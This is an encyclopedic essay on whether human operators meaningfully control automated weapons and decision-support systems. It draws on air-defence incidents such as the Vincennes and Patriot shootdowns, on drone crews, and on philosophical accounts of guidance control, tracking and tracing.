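# Human control when an operator reasons through many technologies

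## The operator, the surrounding tools and the question of control

Human control of automated systems is a topic in the philosophy of technology, engineering and the law of armed conflict. The central figure is the operator, who supervises, directs or approves what a technical system does. Examples include a radiologist who signs off a scan that software has already marked, the safety driver of an automated car and an engineer who approves a software agent's actions. Operators rarely see the situation directly. Sensors, filters, classifiers, rankings and displays determine what information reaches them and in what form, and scholars have long disputed whether a person in that position controls the outcome. Most of this dispute grew out of the use of automated weapons. This section starts with air defence because armed forces have used highly automated air defence systems for decades and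 have had to explain some of the failures in public.

An operator in the control cabin of a missile battery may have about a minute to decide whether an approaching object is hostile. Nobody in the cabin can see the object, so the operator relies on a radar, a good deal of software and a screen. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines twenty-eight air defence systems and several incidents in which crews shot down airliners or friendly jets. It puts the number of armed forces with air defence systems at 89 or more.

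### From radar to button

A radar picks up a series of echoes from an object, and a computer uses them to work out its position, speed and course. The result omits everything else about the object, including its markings and whether anyone is aboard. Bode and Watts quote Thales, maker of the Crotale system, as saying that radar reveals that something is flying, but an infrared camera is needed to tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone. Radar can also show an object that does not exist. In *Patriot Wars*, a memoir of 35 years' work on the American Patriot missile system, Hawley (2017) attributes one such false detection, of a ballistic missile during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, to electromagnetic interference.

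The next step is data fusion, in which software merges the reports of several radars and neighbouring units into a single numbered track. This removes duplicates and disagreements between sensors, and gives the track a continuous identity that no one sensor recorded. But the number attached to an aircraft can change. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. During the four minutes between the airliner's first appearance on the radar and the decision to fire, the ship's Aegis combat system changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, and the old number went to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain did not know about the change, and was told that the contact was descending when it was climbing. Bode and Watts see the change of number as a likely source of the error. Systems can also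 fail to fuse their data at all. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's record in Iraq and found the links between American air defence systems too weak to match one system's tracks with another's, so that a battery could be "very much alone".

The classifier gives the operator what they most want, a label for the detected object. Part of its evidence comes from identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A missing reply is ambiguous, because a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder doesn't answer either. The rest of the evidence comes from comparing the object's speed, course and point of origin with stored profiles. Narrowing a profile excludes more objects that are not missiles, but risks missing a missile that flies a little slower than expected. The Patriot's profile for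 anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, covered models from all over the world, although only Iraq's mattered. In March 2003 a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet that fitted the profile and gave no IFF reply. The screen labelled the jet an "anti-radiation missile" without showing how loosely it fitted the profile.

If the battery is following several tracks at once, its command module ranks them in the order they should be engaged. The ranking follows parameters that people set in advance, so it reflects a judgement about what matters, which the operator receives as a list. The display then shows everything as symbols and a few figures. By the time the operator is asked to approve an engagement, the open question of what the object is and what to do about it has been narrowed to a yes-or-no decision.

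Philosophers of technology use the term mediation for the way technologies shape what a person perceives, believes or decides. Mediation is older than software. During the Battle of Britain, headquarters staff filtered and plotted radar reports by hand before passing them to the squadrons. Today, software called a decision-support system does much of that work. It gathers, filters, evaluates or ranks information for a person who makes the formal decision. On the instrumental view, mediation matters little for control because technologies are neutral tools, and purposes and judgement stay wholly with the user. A missile battery then differs from binoculars and a rifle only in reach. Agency, usually defined as the capacity to act intentionally and for reasons, belongs on this view to the operator and not to the equipment.

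The record gives this view some support. In 1988, the frigate USS Sides received the same radar data as the Vincennes through a data link, but its captain held fire because the contact had not behaved like a combat aircraft. The comparison is imperfect because the Sides had no Aegis system and the Vincennes was in a skirmish with Iranian gunboats, but it suggests that operators can still exercise judgement when they rely on a screen. The screen on the Vincennes also showed the correct altitude. Bode and Watts note that if a senior officer there had checked it, he would have seen the airliner climbing.

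The Patriot is a harder case. The Army had trained its operators to trust the software, which encourages automation bias, the tendency (since measured in experiments) to follow a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. Their trust was reasonable. According to the Defense Science Board, the batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they protected, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same thirty days, more than 4,000 for every hostile missile. At that ratio, falsely labeling one friendly sortie in 20,000 as hostile is enough to add two wrong targets to the nine right ones. The batteries did destroy two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew, even though an operator who accepted all eleven labels would have been right nine times.

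### In the loop, on the loop, and "meaningful" control

For a long time, having a human present seemed enough to ensure control. According to Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), engineers spoke of a person "in the loop" who could halt a system, and policymakers later extended the phrase to "on the loop", which put people at a greater distance. Most writers now use "in the loop" for a person who approves each act beforehand and "on the loop" for one who watches and can intervene. The Patriot missile system has a mode for each. Hawley explains that in semi-automatic mode the battery fires only after the operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it.

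The reasoning for keeping a human present was sound, though limited. Hawley calls engagement software "brittle" because it handles clear-cut cases but leaves ambiguous ones to people, who can judge them only if they have the time and expertise. The standard example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer warning of an American missile attack to be false. A person at the controls can also be held legally accountable. Since 1987, American law has forbidden ballistic missile defences from using lethal fire without an "affirmative human decision". As late as 2020, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a critic of automated weapons, thought that Israel's Iron Dome and the Phalanx ship-defence gun seemed to operate under meaningful control, partly because a human could override them.

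Experience with the people who filled the operator's role undid the confidence in human control. Nobody defined "affirmative human decision", and Hawley found that officials took such requirements to mean little more than "a warm body" at the station. After the Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army cut its crews' training and fielded less experienced operators. A general later asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had no encouraging answer, because people are bad at that kind of watching. A system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

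Approving and intervening are also hard to tell apart, and Bode and Watts draw the line in a different place from Hawley. They consider an operator in the loop only when deliberating about targets or choosing from a list, and on the loop when approving a target that a program has already picked. They add that under time pressure, approval becomes only a chance to veto before a deadline. Several close-in systems take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it.

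The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, which introduced it in 2013 in a paper on British policy towards autonomous weapons. Part of its appeal was tactical, because it let people discuss what humans must do without first agreeing on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Governments had an interest in that definition, and the British one required a machine capable of understanding "higher-level intent", a standard that critics thought no real weapon would meet. The phrase also distinguished control from mere presence. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, writing for Article 36 in 2016, argued that a person who presses a fire button when a computer signals, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense. Meaningful human control is therefore control by people that is real enough to make them morally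 responsible. Nominal control only looks like this, because the person has formal authority over a decision but lacks the knowledge, time or ability to affect it.

States adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" in their treaty talks without settling what it requires, and Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* finds no consensus on the threshold. Bode and Watts propose one for weapons, under which the operator must understand the situation, how the system selects targets and where it is weak, and must be able to scrutinise the machine's choice as well as abort it. Such control does not guarantee better results. An essay in War on the Rocks suggests that for ships' self-defence systems, which respond at superhuman speed, having a human in the loop may be worse than having none. The demand for control must therefore rest at least partly on something other than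 accuracy, and the reason usually given is responsibility.

### Power, understanding and a decision of one's own

"Control" can mean at least three things. A person may have the power to change the outcome, so that their approval or refusal determines whether the missile launches. They may understand the equipment and the situation well enough to use that power well. And they may make the decision themselves, by weighing the reasons rather than giving a drilled response or adopting somebody else's conclusion.

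The operator in the cabin can easily have power alone. Suppose the label is "anti-radiation missile" and the battery is in semi-automatic mode. Nothing will launch without the operator's approval, so the power is complete. But the operator does not know how wide the profile is, or that the IFF equipment has performed badly in exercises, as the Patriot's had. The British Ministry of Defence observed that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. An operator with that training approves the launch. The approval is plainly not well informed, but it is harder to say whether it is the operator's own decision. Someone who relies on a thermometer still makes up their own mind about the fever, and an operator might likewise have good grounds for a policy of trusting the system. A crew that never had the chance to question that policy has a weaker case for calling the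 decision its own.

The three are easier to distinguish in the second Patriot shooting of 2003, which Hawley describes in detail. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look at each track before anything could fire. Then the phantom ballistic missile appeared. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers brought to ready, meaning only to prepare. In automatic mode a ready launcher engages at once, which the director either did not know or did not remember. An interceptor launched, found no ballistic missile where the track had been, and homed in on a US Navy F-18. There would have been no launch without the director's order, but the director had not understood what the order would do and had not decided to fire at anything.

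An Army board nonetheless recommended a reprimand because, it said, there was enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight. In *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023) apply to drivers of automated cars the principle that a person who had no fair opportunity to meet an obligation bears less of the blame. That principle would support Hawley's view. If it holds for the director, and nobody else is clearly at fault, the F-18 case leaves a responsibility gap, a harmful outcome for which no one can fairly be held responsible.

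Poor understanding does not always excuse an operator. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American jets over the Red Sea and destroyed one of them. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Navy investigators found that the data link between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening, the IFF system had a history of faults, and the jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly". The captain had full authority to fire and "low situational awareness". These conditions resemble those in the Patriot cases, but the investigators also found "multiple data points" that should have marked the jets as friendly, The Washington Times (2025) reported, and judged the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". On their account, the captain could have understood the situation but did not, which is a more serious charge than the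 one Hawley would bring against the tactical director.

### Five positions

There are five main answers to the question of whether the operator controls the outcome. The most pessimistic is that the surrounding tools displace the operator's agency, leaving a person to carry out what the machinery has in effect already decided. A second view is that a system is under human control if its behaviour tracks the relevant human reasons and facts, and if its outcomes trace back to at least one person who understood the system and their own responsibility for it. That person need not be the one who presses the button. Others hold that a tool can, under the right conditions, become part of the operator's own reasoning, so that relying on it is still a way of thinking. Defenders of the hybrid-agency thesis say that agency belongs only to the combination of people and technologies. The fifth view, found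 in Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* among other works, is that designers, commanders and lawmakers must secure control well before the operator sits down, because the operator often has the least of it.

They disagree about whether the tools inform the operator's judgement, take it over or become part of it, and about whether a final say amounts to control when the evidence behind it comes from the tools.

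## The view that surrounding tools displace the operator's agency

Elke Schwarz (2021), in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, defends the most pessimistic of the five answers. She claims that AI-enabled weapons gradually remove the conditions a person needs to act as a moral agent, even when that person still gives the order to fire.

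Schwarz is discussing weapons whose operators accept or refuse targets suggested by software. One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army programme for ground vehicles that aims to let crews find, identify and engage targets three times faster than they can by hand. The software lists "objects of interest" without determining whether they are hostile, and a soldier picks from the list. Project Maven, which has run since 2017, applies machine learning to drone video in much the same way. Officials stress that in both programmes a human triggers any lethal action. Schwarz accepts this but thinks it does very little to settle whether the operator is in control.

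### From neutral tools to cognitive assemblages

Schwarz finds that most policy discussion of weapons takes the instrumental view that tools are neutral, which she thinks is reasonable for a rifle or a tank. The view is also convenient, because there is always a user to hold accountable. But she objects that it leaves out how a device changes what its users want to do and what they regard as justified. *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a shorter version of her argument published on the International Committee of the Red Cross blog in 2018, illustrates this with telephones. Landlines and smartphones both let people talk at a distance, but smartphones have also changed what their owners pay attention to and expect, though hardly anyone bought one for that purpose.

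Her second complaint is about machine learning. The engineers behind AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go players, chose its goal, data and training method, but one of them said the moves it then came up with were "out of our hands". A soldier with a rifle, by contrast, may miss but knows how pulling the trigger produces the shot.

These complaints support different conclusions. The smartphone example shows that a tool can influence a person's aims, but people remain in control of many decisions that friends, books and advertisements have influenced. The AlphaGo example comes closer to showing a loss of control, though only for someone who needs to understand the program's moves and cannot. Influence alone could not establish Schwarz's conclusion that the human is "increasingly displaced", so that conclusion depends mostly on her later account of what operators cannot know or do.

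Schwarz replaces the user and the tool with what the literary scholar Katherine Hayles calls a cognitive assemblage, a network of people and devices in which the choices of each affect the others. Hayles (2016), in *Cognitive Assemblages*, defines cognition broadly as using information to make choices within a context, so target-recognition software counts as cognitive without being conscious. Hayles (2022), in *Ethics for cognitive assemblages*, holds that such networks now do most of the work in developed countries, and that many of their members share cognition, agency and intentionality. On this description, a targeting system includes the sensors, the data links, the trained model, its designers, the display and the operator. Schwarz therefore treats the operator as one interacting part of the system and not simply as its controller.

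Hayles uses "agency" more broadly than usual. In *Can computers create meaning* (2019) she rejects the assumption that only humans have agency, value and cognition. Schwarz partly agrees. She accepts that devices can shape what people do, but reserves moral agency for humans, who can show mercy, feel pity or make a sacrifice that no program called for. This restriction makes Schwarz's view pessimistic, because no machine can take on the moral agency that an operator loses.

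### What an operator would need

Schwarz takes her standard of moral agency from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In their account, a person has guidance control when they act from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. Schwarz draws several conditions from this account. Operators must see themselves as moral agents among other people with values and expectations. They must know enough to foresee the likely consequences of their acts. The process that leads to the decision must be their own, which rules out duress and undue influence. Schwarz adds that operators must have the ethical awareness to notice when a situation raises a moral question, which is harder when the situation reaches them as a list of objects.

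A working abort button meets none of these conditions. Schwarz can therefore grant that the operator of a Patriot battery has complete power over the launch and still deny that the operator acts as a moral agent. Her argument is weakest on "undue influence". Training, orders and colleagues all influence a soldier's decision, and Schwarz gives no test for when a machine's influence becomes undue. She instead describes three limits on the operator, which she calls cognitive, epistemic and temporal.

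### Habit, ignorance and speed

She relies on the roboticist Noel Sharkey for the cognitive limit. He distinguishes slow, deliberate reasoning from the fast, automatic reasoning people use for routine events. When people reason automatically, they play down doubt, fit fragments into a familiar story and overlook the absence of evidence. Deliberate reasoning can override this when something is new or serious, but that becomes less likely as systems get faster and more autonomous, and automation bias is one result.

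Schwarz also draws on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman to explain why people defer to software. People cannot see into one another's minds, so they infer intentions from behaviour. They do the same with a machine whose workings they cannot see, and come to treat it as an expert and themselves as its students. As support, Schwarz cites a 2017 study which found that military personnel attribute something like a mind to autonomous weapons. She calls the study influential, but it is a master's thesis. Also, people who talk about a machine as though it had a mind do not necessarily obey it.

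She concedes that training and long experience with a particular system might overcome the cognitive limit, but replies that AI systems need frequent software updates and adjustments. To intervene well, an operator has to match what is on the screen to a mental model in long-term memory, and that model takes time to build. If the software changes every few weeks, the operator's model may be out of date.

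The epistemic limit is that operators do not know what the system's output is based on. In one well-known case, a neural network that seemed to distinguish wolves from dogs had learned to detect snow, because the wolves in its training photographs usually stood on it. Someone who saw only the labels would not have known that the network might mislabel a dog on snow. Models also leave out whatever nobody has turned into data, and Schwarz thinks that enmity, friendship and social relations are much harder to label than chairs or cats. Yet in a war among civilians, the main difficulty is telling enemies from neighbours. Explanations can also take years to find, as they did after the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms took 600 points off the Dow Jones index within minutes.

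Schwarz argues that a human commander is easier to question, because an operator who receives a doubtful order usually knows something about the commander's training, preferences and prejudices, and can judge whether to challenge it. Researchers have found that the vision systems of automated vehicles recognise pedestrians with darker skin less reliably. An operator who received target suggestions from a system with a similar flaw might have no comparable reason to suspect them. However, the wolf example also shows that such flaws can be detected. The researchers trained the faulty network on purpose to test a method of showing users which parts of an image had produced the label, and the method revealed that the network was relying on snow.

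The most obvious limit is time. Schwarz doubts that anyone can exercise moral judgement at the speed of a ship-defence system such as Phalanx. She also sees a subtler pressure in software that predicts and recommends. A recommended strike seems more urgent than a description of the situation, and it favours action over deliberation.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics and whom Schwarz quotes throughout, was already worried about speed and missing information. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine they have made. His evidence included checkers programs that could outplay their programmer after ten to twenty hours of play. He allowed that people might eventually understand everything such a machine did, but argued that their criticism would come too late to be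 useful if understanding took longer than the machine's task.

Wiener argued that an off switch does not solve this, because people may "lack information on which to base consideration of such an action". He compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because the body sends no reliable signals about its own position. Similarly, an operator with a working switch but no timely information cannot judge when to use it.

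People can lose control of even a slow process if they learn of a mistake only after the damage is done. Wiener imagined a factory owner who programs a bottle-making line for maximum output, learns too late that production should have stopped six months earlier, and goes bankrupt. The owner could have halted the line on any day in those six months. Where people cannot intervene in time, Wiener concluded, they "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. This advice places human control at an earlier stage, when people choose the machine's purpose. Schwarz adopts Wiener's warnings but gives this advice less emphasis.

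She also repeats Wiener's view that the brain is better than machines in the higher areas of logic. That view was fair in 1960 but is a poor assumption now, though none of the three limits depends on it.

### What drone operators see

Drone crews are a much-discussed example of people who fight through screens. A human pilot usually controls the aircraft and its weapons, so these crews show how a camera and a display affect perception even when no AI selects targets.

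*'Looking Through a Soda Straw'* (Queisner, 2017) takes its title from how drone crews describe their view, and examines the equipment that produces it. One newer design for a ground control station has six 24-inch touchscreens. The upper row surrounds the crew with a computer-generated landscape 120 degrees wide, with the live video in a small frame in the middle. Most of the apparent view of the battlefield is therefore a model of the terrain, and people appear only inside the frame. The sensor operator, who sits beside the pilot, steers the camera, sets the magnification and chooses between infrared and daylight images, and so decides what both of them can see.

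Queisner draws on a doctoral study of Reaper drone crews by Timothy Cullen, a former US Air Force pilot. Instructors told trainees to "become the camera" and to imagine themselves looking down from the belly of the aircraft. After a couple of hundred hours, sensor operators were tilting their heads and straining in front of the monitor as if to see round an object. The instructors valued this because they believed that operators who felt present held their attention longer and noticed movement more easily. Queisner objects to it because operators need to understand how the images influence their decisions, which is harder when they no longer separate their own sight from the sensor's picture. Cullen's observations are consistent with both views, since an absorbed operator may notice more in the image but think less about the limits of what it shows.

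Operators tend to fill in what they cannot see. Schwarz cites the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who calls this "narrative infilling". Once a technological frame is in place, operators interpret ambiguous details within it, ignore the gaps and pass moral judgement on the result. If an analyst has already tagged a house as a meeting place for insurgents, a man carrying a long object through its gate at night looks like a man with a rifle, although the same image at an ordinary farm would have looked like a man with a spade.

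Gusterson (2016), in *Drone*, also describes how completely the screen can absorb operators. One who worked night shifts began to dream in infrared, and an officer whose drone was about to crash thousands of miles away reached for an ejection seat. But another pilot crashed a drone because she did not realise it was flying upside down. An operator can feel present in the aircraft and still miss something basic that anyone aboard would have noticed.

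Recordings of such missions show less about what operators saw than they seem to. In 2010 WikiLeaks published video from a US helicopter whose crew had killed Iraqi civilians in Baghdad in 2007. Queisner cites a study by Gerrit Walczak, who argues that the video alone cannot explain the crew's decision, because it does not show how their display, its resolution and the light affected what they saw.

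Many writers have concluded that screens cut operators off morally. *Drone Personnel* (2017) collects several such claims, including that crews have no emotional or psychological connection to the battlefield. Coeckelbergh (2013), in *Drones, information technology, and distance*, starts from a similar position. Following Aristotle, he holds that people are responsible only if nobody forces them and they know what they are doing. Fighters at arm's length have that knowledge because they see the opponent's face and fear. Weapons with longer ranges, from the spear to the bomber, increasingly reduce that knowledge and make killing easier, and drones would seem to do this the most.

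Press interviews with drone crews led Coeckelbergh to revise this view. Crews spend most of their time on surveillance and may follow one person for days or months before a strike. One colonel spoke of seeing "mothers with children" and "kids playing soccer". An operator who had once dropped bombs without knowing whom they hit said that drone crews see people's faces before a strike and weeping women after it. Coeckelbergh uses the term "empathic bridging" for this effect, in which the camera used to find a target also helps operators imagine that person's life. Later work reports similar experiences. Johnston Huntington and Eckert (2022) quote an operator who said of one target, "We watched his whole life unfold." *Drone Pilots*, which draws on the diaries of drone personnel, describes a "distanciated intimacy" and workers who felt torn about whether what they did was right.

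This testimony shows that a target on a screen need not seem less human to the operator, but how much more it shows is unclear. Coeckelbergh admits that press reports are a limited source and that empathy does not seem to prevent operators from killing. Stress among crews is also poor evidence of moral engagement. Vidauskytė (2025), in *Trumpa drono operatoriaus fenomenologija* (a short phenomenology of the drone operator), reports studies that found exhaustion or burnout in 14 to 46 per cent of operators, and attributes it mostly to long shifts, poor sleep and too little time with family, not to guilt.

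Coeckelbergh's cases count against part of Schwarz's argument, because these operators plainly notice that they face a moral question. But they may not know enough to answer it. An operator who watches a man play with his children for months learns that he has a family, but not why he is on a target list or whether he belongs there. Intelligence analysts, lawyers and officials elsewhere decide that, and Coeckelbergh himself asks who is responsible for the knowledge that somebody is a target. Empathic bridging also takes time. ATLAS and Maven are meant to speed up targeting, and an operator who has seconds for each target will not learn how that person lives.

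### Moral skill and the legal concept

Schwarz ends with the paradox that people turn to new technology partly to reduce morally risky decisions, but may lose the ability to make such decisions well if they stop making them. She calls this loss a de-skilling of moral faculties. Her argument resembles the philosopher Albert Borgmann's account of modern devices, which Coeckelbergh applies to drones. In Borgmann's account, a device supplies what people want without requiring much skill or effort, and they gradually stop understanding how it works and what they are doing with it.

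Schwarz offers this as a philosophical prediction, without measurements. It assumes that moral judgement, like a craft, improves with practice and fades without it. That is plausible for the perceptual part of the skill, such as noticing that a supposed military convoy looks wrong. It is less clear for the moral part, because repeatedly deciding to kill may blunt a person's sensitivity instead of training it. Recruits who have only ever worked from target lists have no such skill to lose, so the worry for them is that they will fail to learn it. Apart from any effect on skill, Schwarz believes that killing should always remain "a troubling and morally challenging act", so she would object to an easy decision even if it were accurate.

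She nevertheless wants to keep meaningful human control as a legal concept, because it can secure a minimum of human involvement and counters the idea that full autonomy is inevitable and desirable. In the 2018 article she asks only that nobody confuse the legal concept with an operator's moral agency. Some supporters would deny that they ever confused the two. According to a commentary from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, meaningful human control referred to processes and rules that humans create and govern, and never to direct physical control over weapons. If that is right, Schwarz's argument applies to control by the operator and leaves open whether people can exercise control elsewhere.

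Johnson (2025), in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, shares her diagnosis but not her pessimism. He describes military decision-support systems as "active participants" in decisions and warns that they may undermine moral agency. His remedies include mandatory override mechanisms, systems for calibrating trust and training for specific contexts. Wiener's reasoning implies that the override is the weakest remedy, because it gives operators more power when they mainly need more information.

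### Does the argument prove too much?

Spectacles alter what their wearer sees, a map shows only the few features of a landscape that its maker chose to keep, and plain radar shows an aircraft as a dot. If relying on such tools displaces agency, hardly anyone has acted as an agent in war for centuries, so the argument must be wrong somewhere. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, describe a military case that supports this objection. A fighter pilot who engages an enemy beyond visual range may have seconds to decide, relies entirely on sensors and computers for information, and leaves computers to guide the missile. Horowitz and Scharre hold that this pilot has meaningful control, and that any usable concept of control must account for how people have used weapons to date.

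Horowitz and Scharre assert this about the pilot more than they argue for it, and the Patriot's record suggests that a weapon's long service does not prove that its operators control it. But Schwarz's general remarks about assemblages do little to answer the objection. She says that people in technologically advanced militaries have always worked inside such systems, and that AI will make their situation "much more pronounced". If the difference is one of degree, she needs to explain where the trouble begins.

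Her best reply would be to drop the claim that mediation itself displaces agency, and argue instead from opacity, speed and frequent updating. People can learn how spectacles, maps and radar distort, and allow for it. Someone who wears spectacles can take them off and compare. A map has a legend and stays the same from day to day, and its reader can check it against the ground. Radar operators know from training that the set cannot show an aircraft's markings, and this limit stays the same from year to year. With a neural network, nobody may be able to say which features it uses to identify a target, and an update may change them overnight.

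An operator has no good way to tell a sound recommendation from an unsound one when the system is opaque, was recently updated and leaves only a few seconds to decide. People who cannot understand a tool can rely on a long record of its effects, as doctors did when they responsibly prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But every substantial update puts that record in doubt if users cannot see what changed. They could still check each result against independent evidence, as a radiologist can examine the scan that software has marked, but a fast system does not leave time for this.

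The comparison with spectacles doesn't refute this version of the argument, but this version applies to fewer cases. It gives no reason to distrust a classifier that an army has tested for years and left unchanged, or one whose users have an afternoon to check its output. The fighter pilot is a mixed case. If the sensors seldom change and their faults are well known, the pilot can allow for those faults, but a few seconds is little time to do so.

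### Which limits depend on design

Engineers and commanders could remove much of the cognitive limit. Schwarz grants that training might help, and whoever schedules updates can make them less often or give operators time to relearn the system. The preference for quick reasoning is part of human psychology, but a display can encourage or restrain it. The Patriot's designers, for instance, could have made its screen show how well a track fitted its label.

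Better design can address only part of the epistemic limit. Armed forces can record where training data came from, test for flaws such as the snow behind the wolves, and show operators how uncertain a label is. No model can include everything, and old data will mislead when an enemy changes tactics, but maps and human scouts have the same weaknesses. Opacity is a more distinctive problem. Schwarz points to a "performance-understandability trade-off", in which the systems sophisticated enough for complex surroundings also tend to be the hardest to understand. As long as that holds, operators may have to work without a full explanation of each output, but they can still have a record of how the system performs if it stays the same long enough to build one.

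Time pressure is sometimes a choice. An army can choose not to process targets three times faster, unless perhaps an enemy does so first, and a drone crew that has watched a house for a week can usually wait another hour. People who supervise a software agent can make it stop for approval if they accept slower work. But when a missile is seconds away from a ship, its speed sets the deadline, and no training, explanation or interface will give the crew time to deliberate about that engagement. They can still decide whether to switch the system on, where, and against what kinds of target, but only before the missile appears.

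## The view that control means responsiveness to human reasons

If people can deliberate only before the missile appears, perhaps they exercise control then. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) defend a view of this kind in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, arguing that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even if nobody approves the individual shot. Like Schwarz, they start from guidance control, but they reach a more hopeful conclusion because they apply it to the whole system, not only to the operator.

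### Guidance control

Fischer and Ravizza set out their theory in a 1998 book about responsibility for everyday actions, not for what machines do. The theory depends on a distinction between regulative control and guidance control. As Fischer explains in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (2006), a person has regulative control if they could have chosen and done something else. Guidance control depends only on how the action actually came about, and Fischer holds that responsibility requires no more control than this. His earlier article *Responsibility and Self Expression* (1999) makes the same point by distinguishing being in control of one's behaviour from having control over it.

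Suppose an operator studies a track, correctly concludes that it is an enemy missile and presses the button. Unknown to the operator, the software would have fired a second later anyway. On Fischer's view, the operator still guided the launch and can be responsible for it, despite being unable to prevent it. Control therefore does not strictly require the power to change the outcome, though that power seems like the least it could involve.

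In Fischer and Ravizza's definition, people exercise guidance control when an action comes from their own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. A mechanism is whatever process leads to the action, such as deliberation or habit. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain that a moderately reasons-responsive mechanism must be receptive to reasons and at least weakly reactive to them. It is receptive if, in a range of possible situations, the person would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently. Some of the reasons they can recognise must be moral, and the pattern of reasons they recognise must make sense. Someone who would see that $5 million is too much for a concert ticket, but not that $6 million is, fails this test. The mechanism is weakly reactive if, in at least one possible situation, the person recognises a sufficient reason to act differently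 and does so for that reason.

The test applies to the process that produced the decision, not to the person's general abilities. A thoughtful crew member may approve a launch through a drilled response that would have been the same if the screen had shown a climbing airliner. The process behind that approval did not respond to reasons, even though the crew member is generally able to.

The mechanism must also be the person's own. Fischer thinks people acquire this ownership gradually, through moral education. They learn that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly react to them with praise or resentment. In coming to believe this, they take responsibility for how they make decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of settling an important matter by tossing a coin. Anyone who does this knowingly has adopted the method and cannot use it as an excuse. Brainwashing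 and subliminal persuasion fail the ownership condition because, although the resulting behaviour may respond to reasons, those reasons are somebody else's.

### Tracking and tracing

Fischer and Ravizza were mainly thinking of processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the idea that tools can be parts of a mind, and let the mechanism include operators, software and the interfaces between them. They then turn each half of guidance control into a condition on this larger system.

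On this view, responsiveness to human reasons is called "tracking", a term from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick was responding to Edmund Gettier's discovery that a belief can be true and well supported without being knowledge. For example, a viewer might watch Roger Federer win the Wimbledon final without realising that rain has stopped play and the broadcaster is showing last year's match. If Federer then wins this year's final too, the viewer's belief that he is champion is true, but the viewer would have believed it even if Federer had lost. Nozick therefore held that, to count as knowledge, a belief must follow the truth in other possible situations as well as the actual one.

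On this view, a weapon that must detect children near a target has to meet two requirements. It would report children if they were present, and it would not report any if there were none. A good record is not enough, because it may depend on a coincidence, as it did for the classifier that had learned to detect snow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system that works with probabilities to pass if it is reliable enough for its purpose, and people have to decide how reliable that is.

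The system must track moral reasons as well as facts. If the relevant people had a different reason, for instance because the supposed children turned out to be young men carrying explosives, the system would have to change its behaviour to match.

The ownership requirement becomes a tracing requirement. Philosophers already use "tracing" for cases such as the drunk driver, who can't drive safely at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from one person's earlier choices to the choices of everyone who designs, deploys or uses a system. At least one of these people must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

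Their example is an airliner's collision-avoidance system, which takes over in split-second emergencies. A pilot may be unable to correct it in flight, but should have checked beforehand, or had someone else check, that the cockpit would allow them to do their duty. Responsibility traces back to the pilot if they neglected this, or to the engineers if the pilot reasonably relied on them and they did their work badly. Designers are also obliged not to make such checks impossible or unreasonably difficult.

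### Why the controller need not be the operator

Neither condition has to involve the person at the screen. A system may track the reasons of its designers, or of the legislators who wrote the rules it follows, and the person who understands it may be a commander far away. Some critics of autonomous weapons say a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject this requirement because they think people can have control in the moral sense even from a distance in space and time, and through a good deal of technology.

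Later writers have used this part of the account. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on teams of people and robot swarms, treats control as a property of the whole system of people and machines, from design and training to deployment and review. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts both conditions to research that relies on machine learning, and stresses that they need to hold for only some of the many people involved.

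An air-defence battery can meet both conditions while its operator does almost nothing. Suppose engineers have built its missile profile around the weapons the enemy has. The commander has studied the test results and knows how often friendly transponders fail to reply. Because a friendly jet with a faulty transponder could fit the profile, the commander allows automatic fire only in a sector closed to friendly and civilian aircraft. If an airliner strayed into the sector, its speed and climb would not fit the profile and the battery would hold fire. If the commander reopened the sector, the battery would again wait for approval before firing. The battery's behaviour responds to the facts and the commander's reasons, and the commander accepts responsibility for it.

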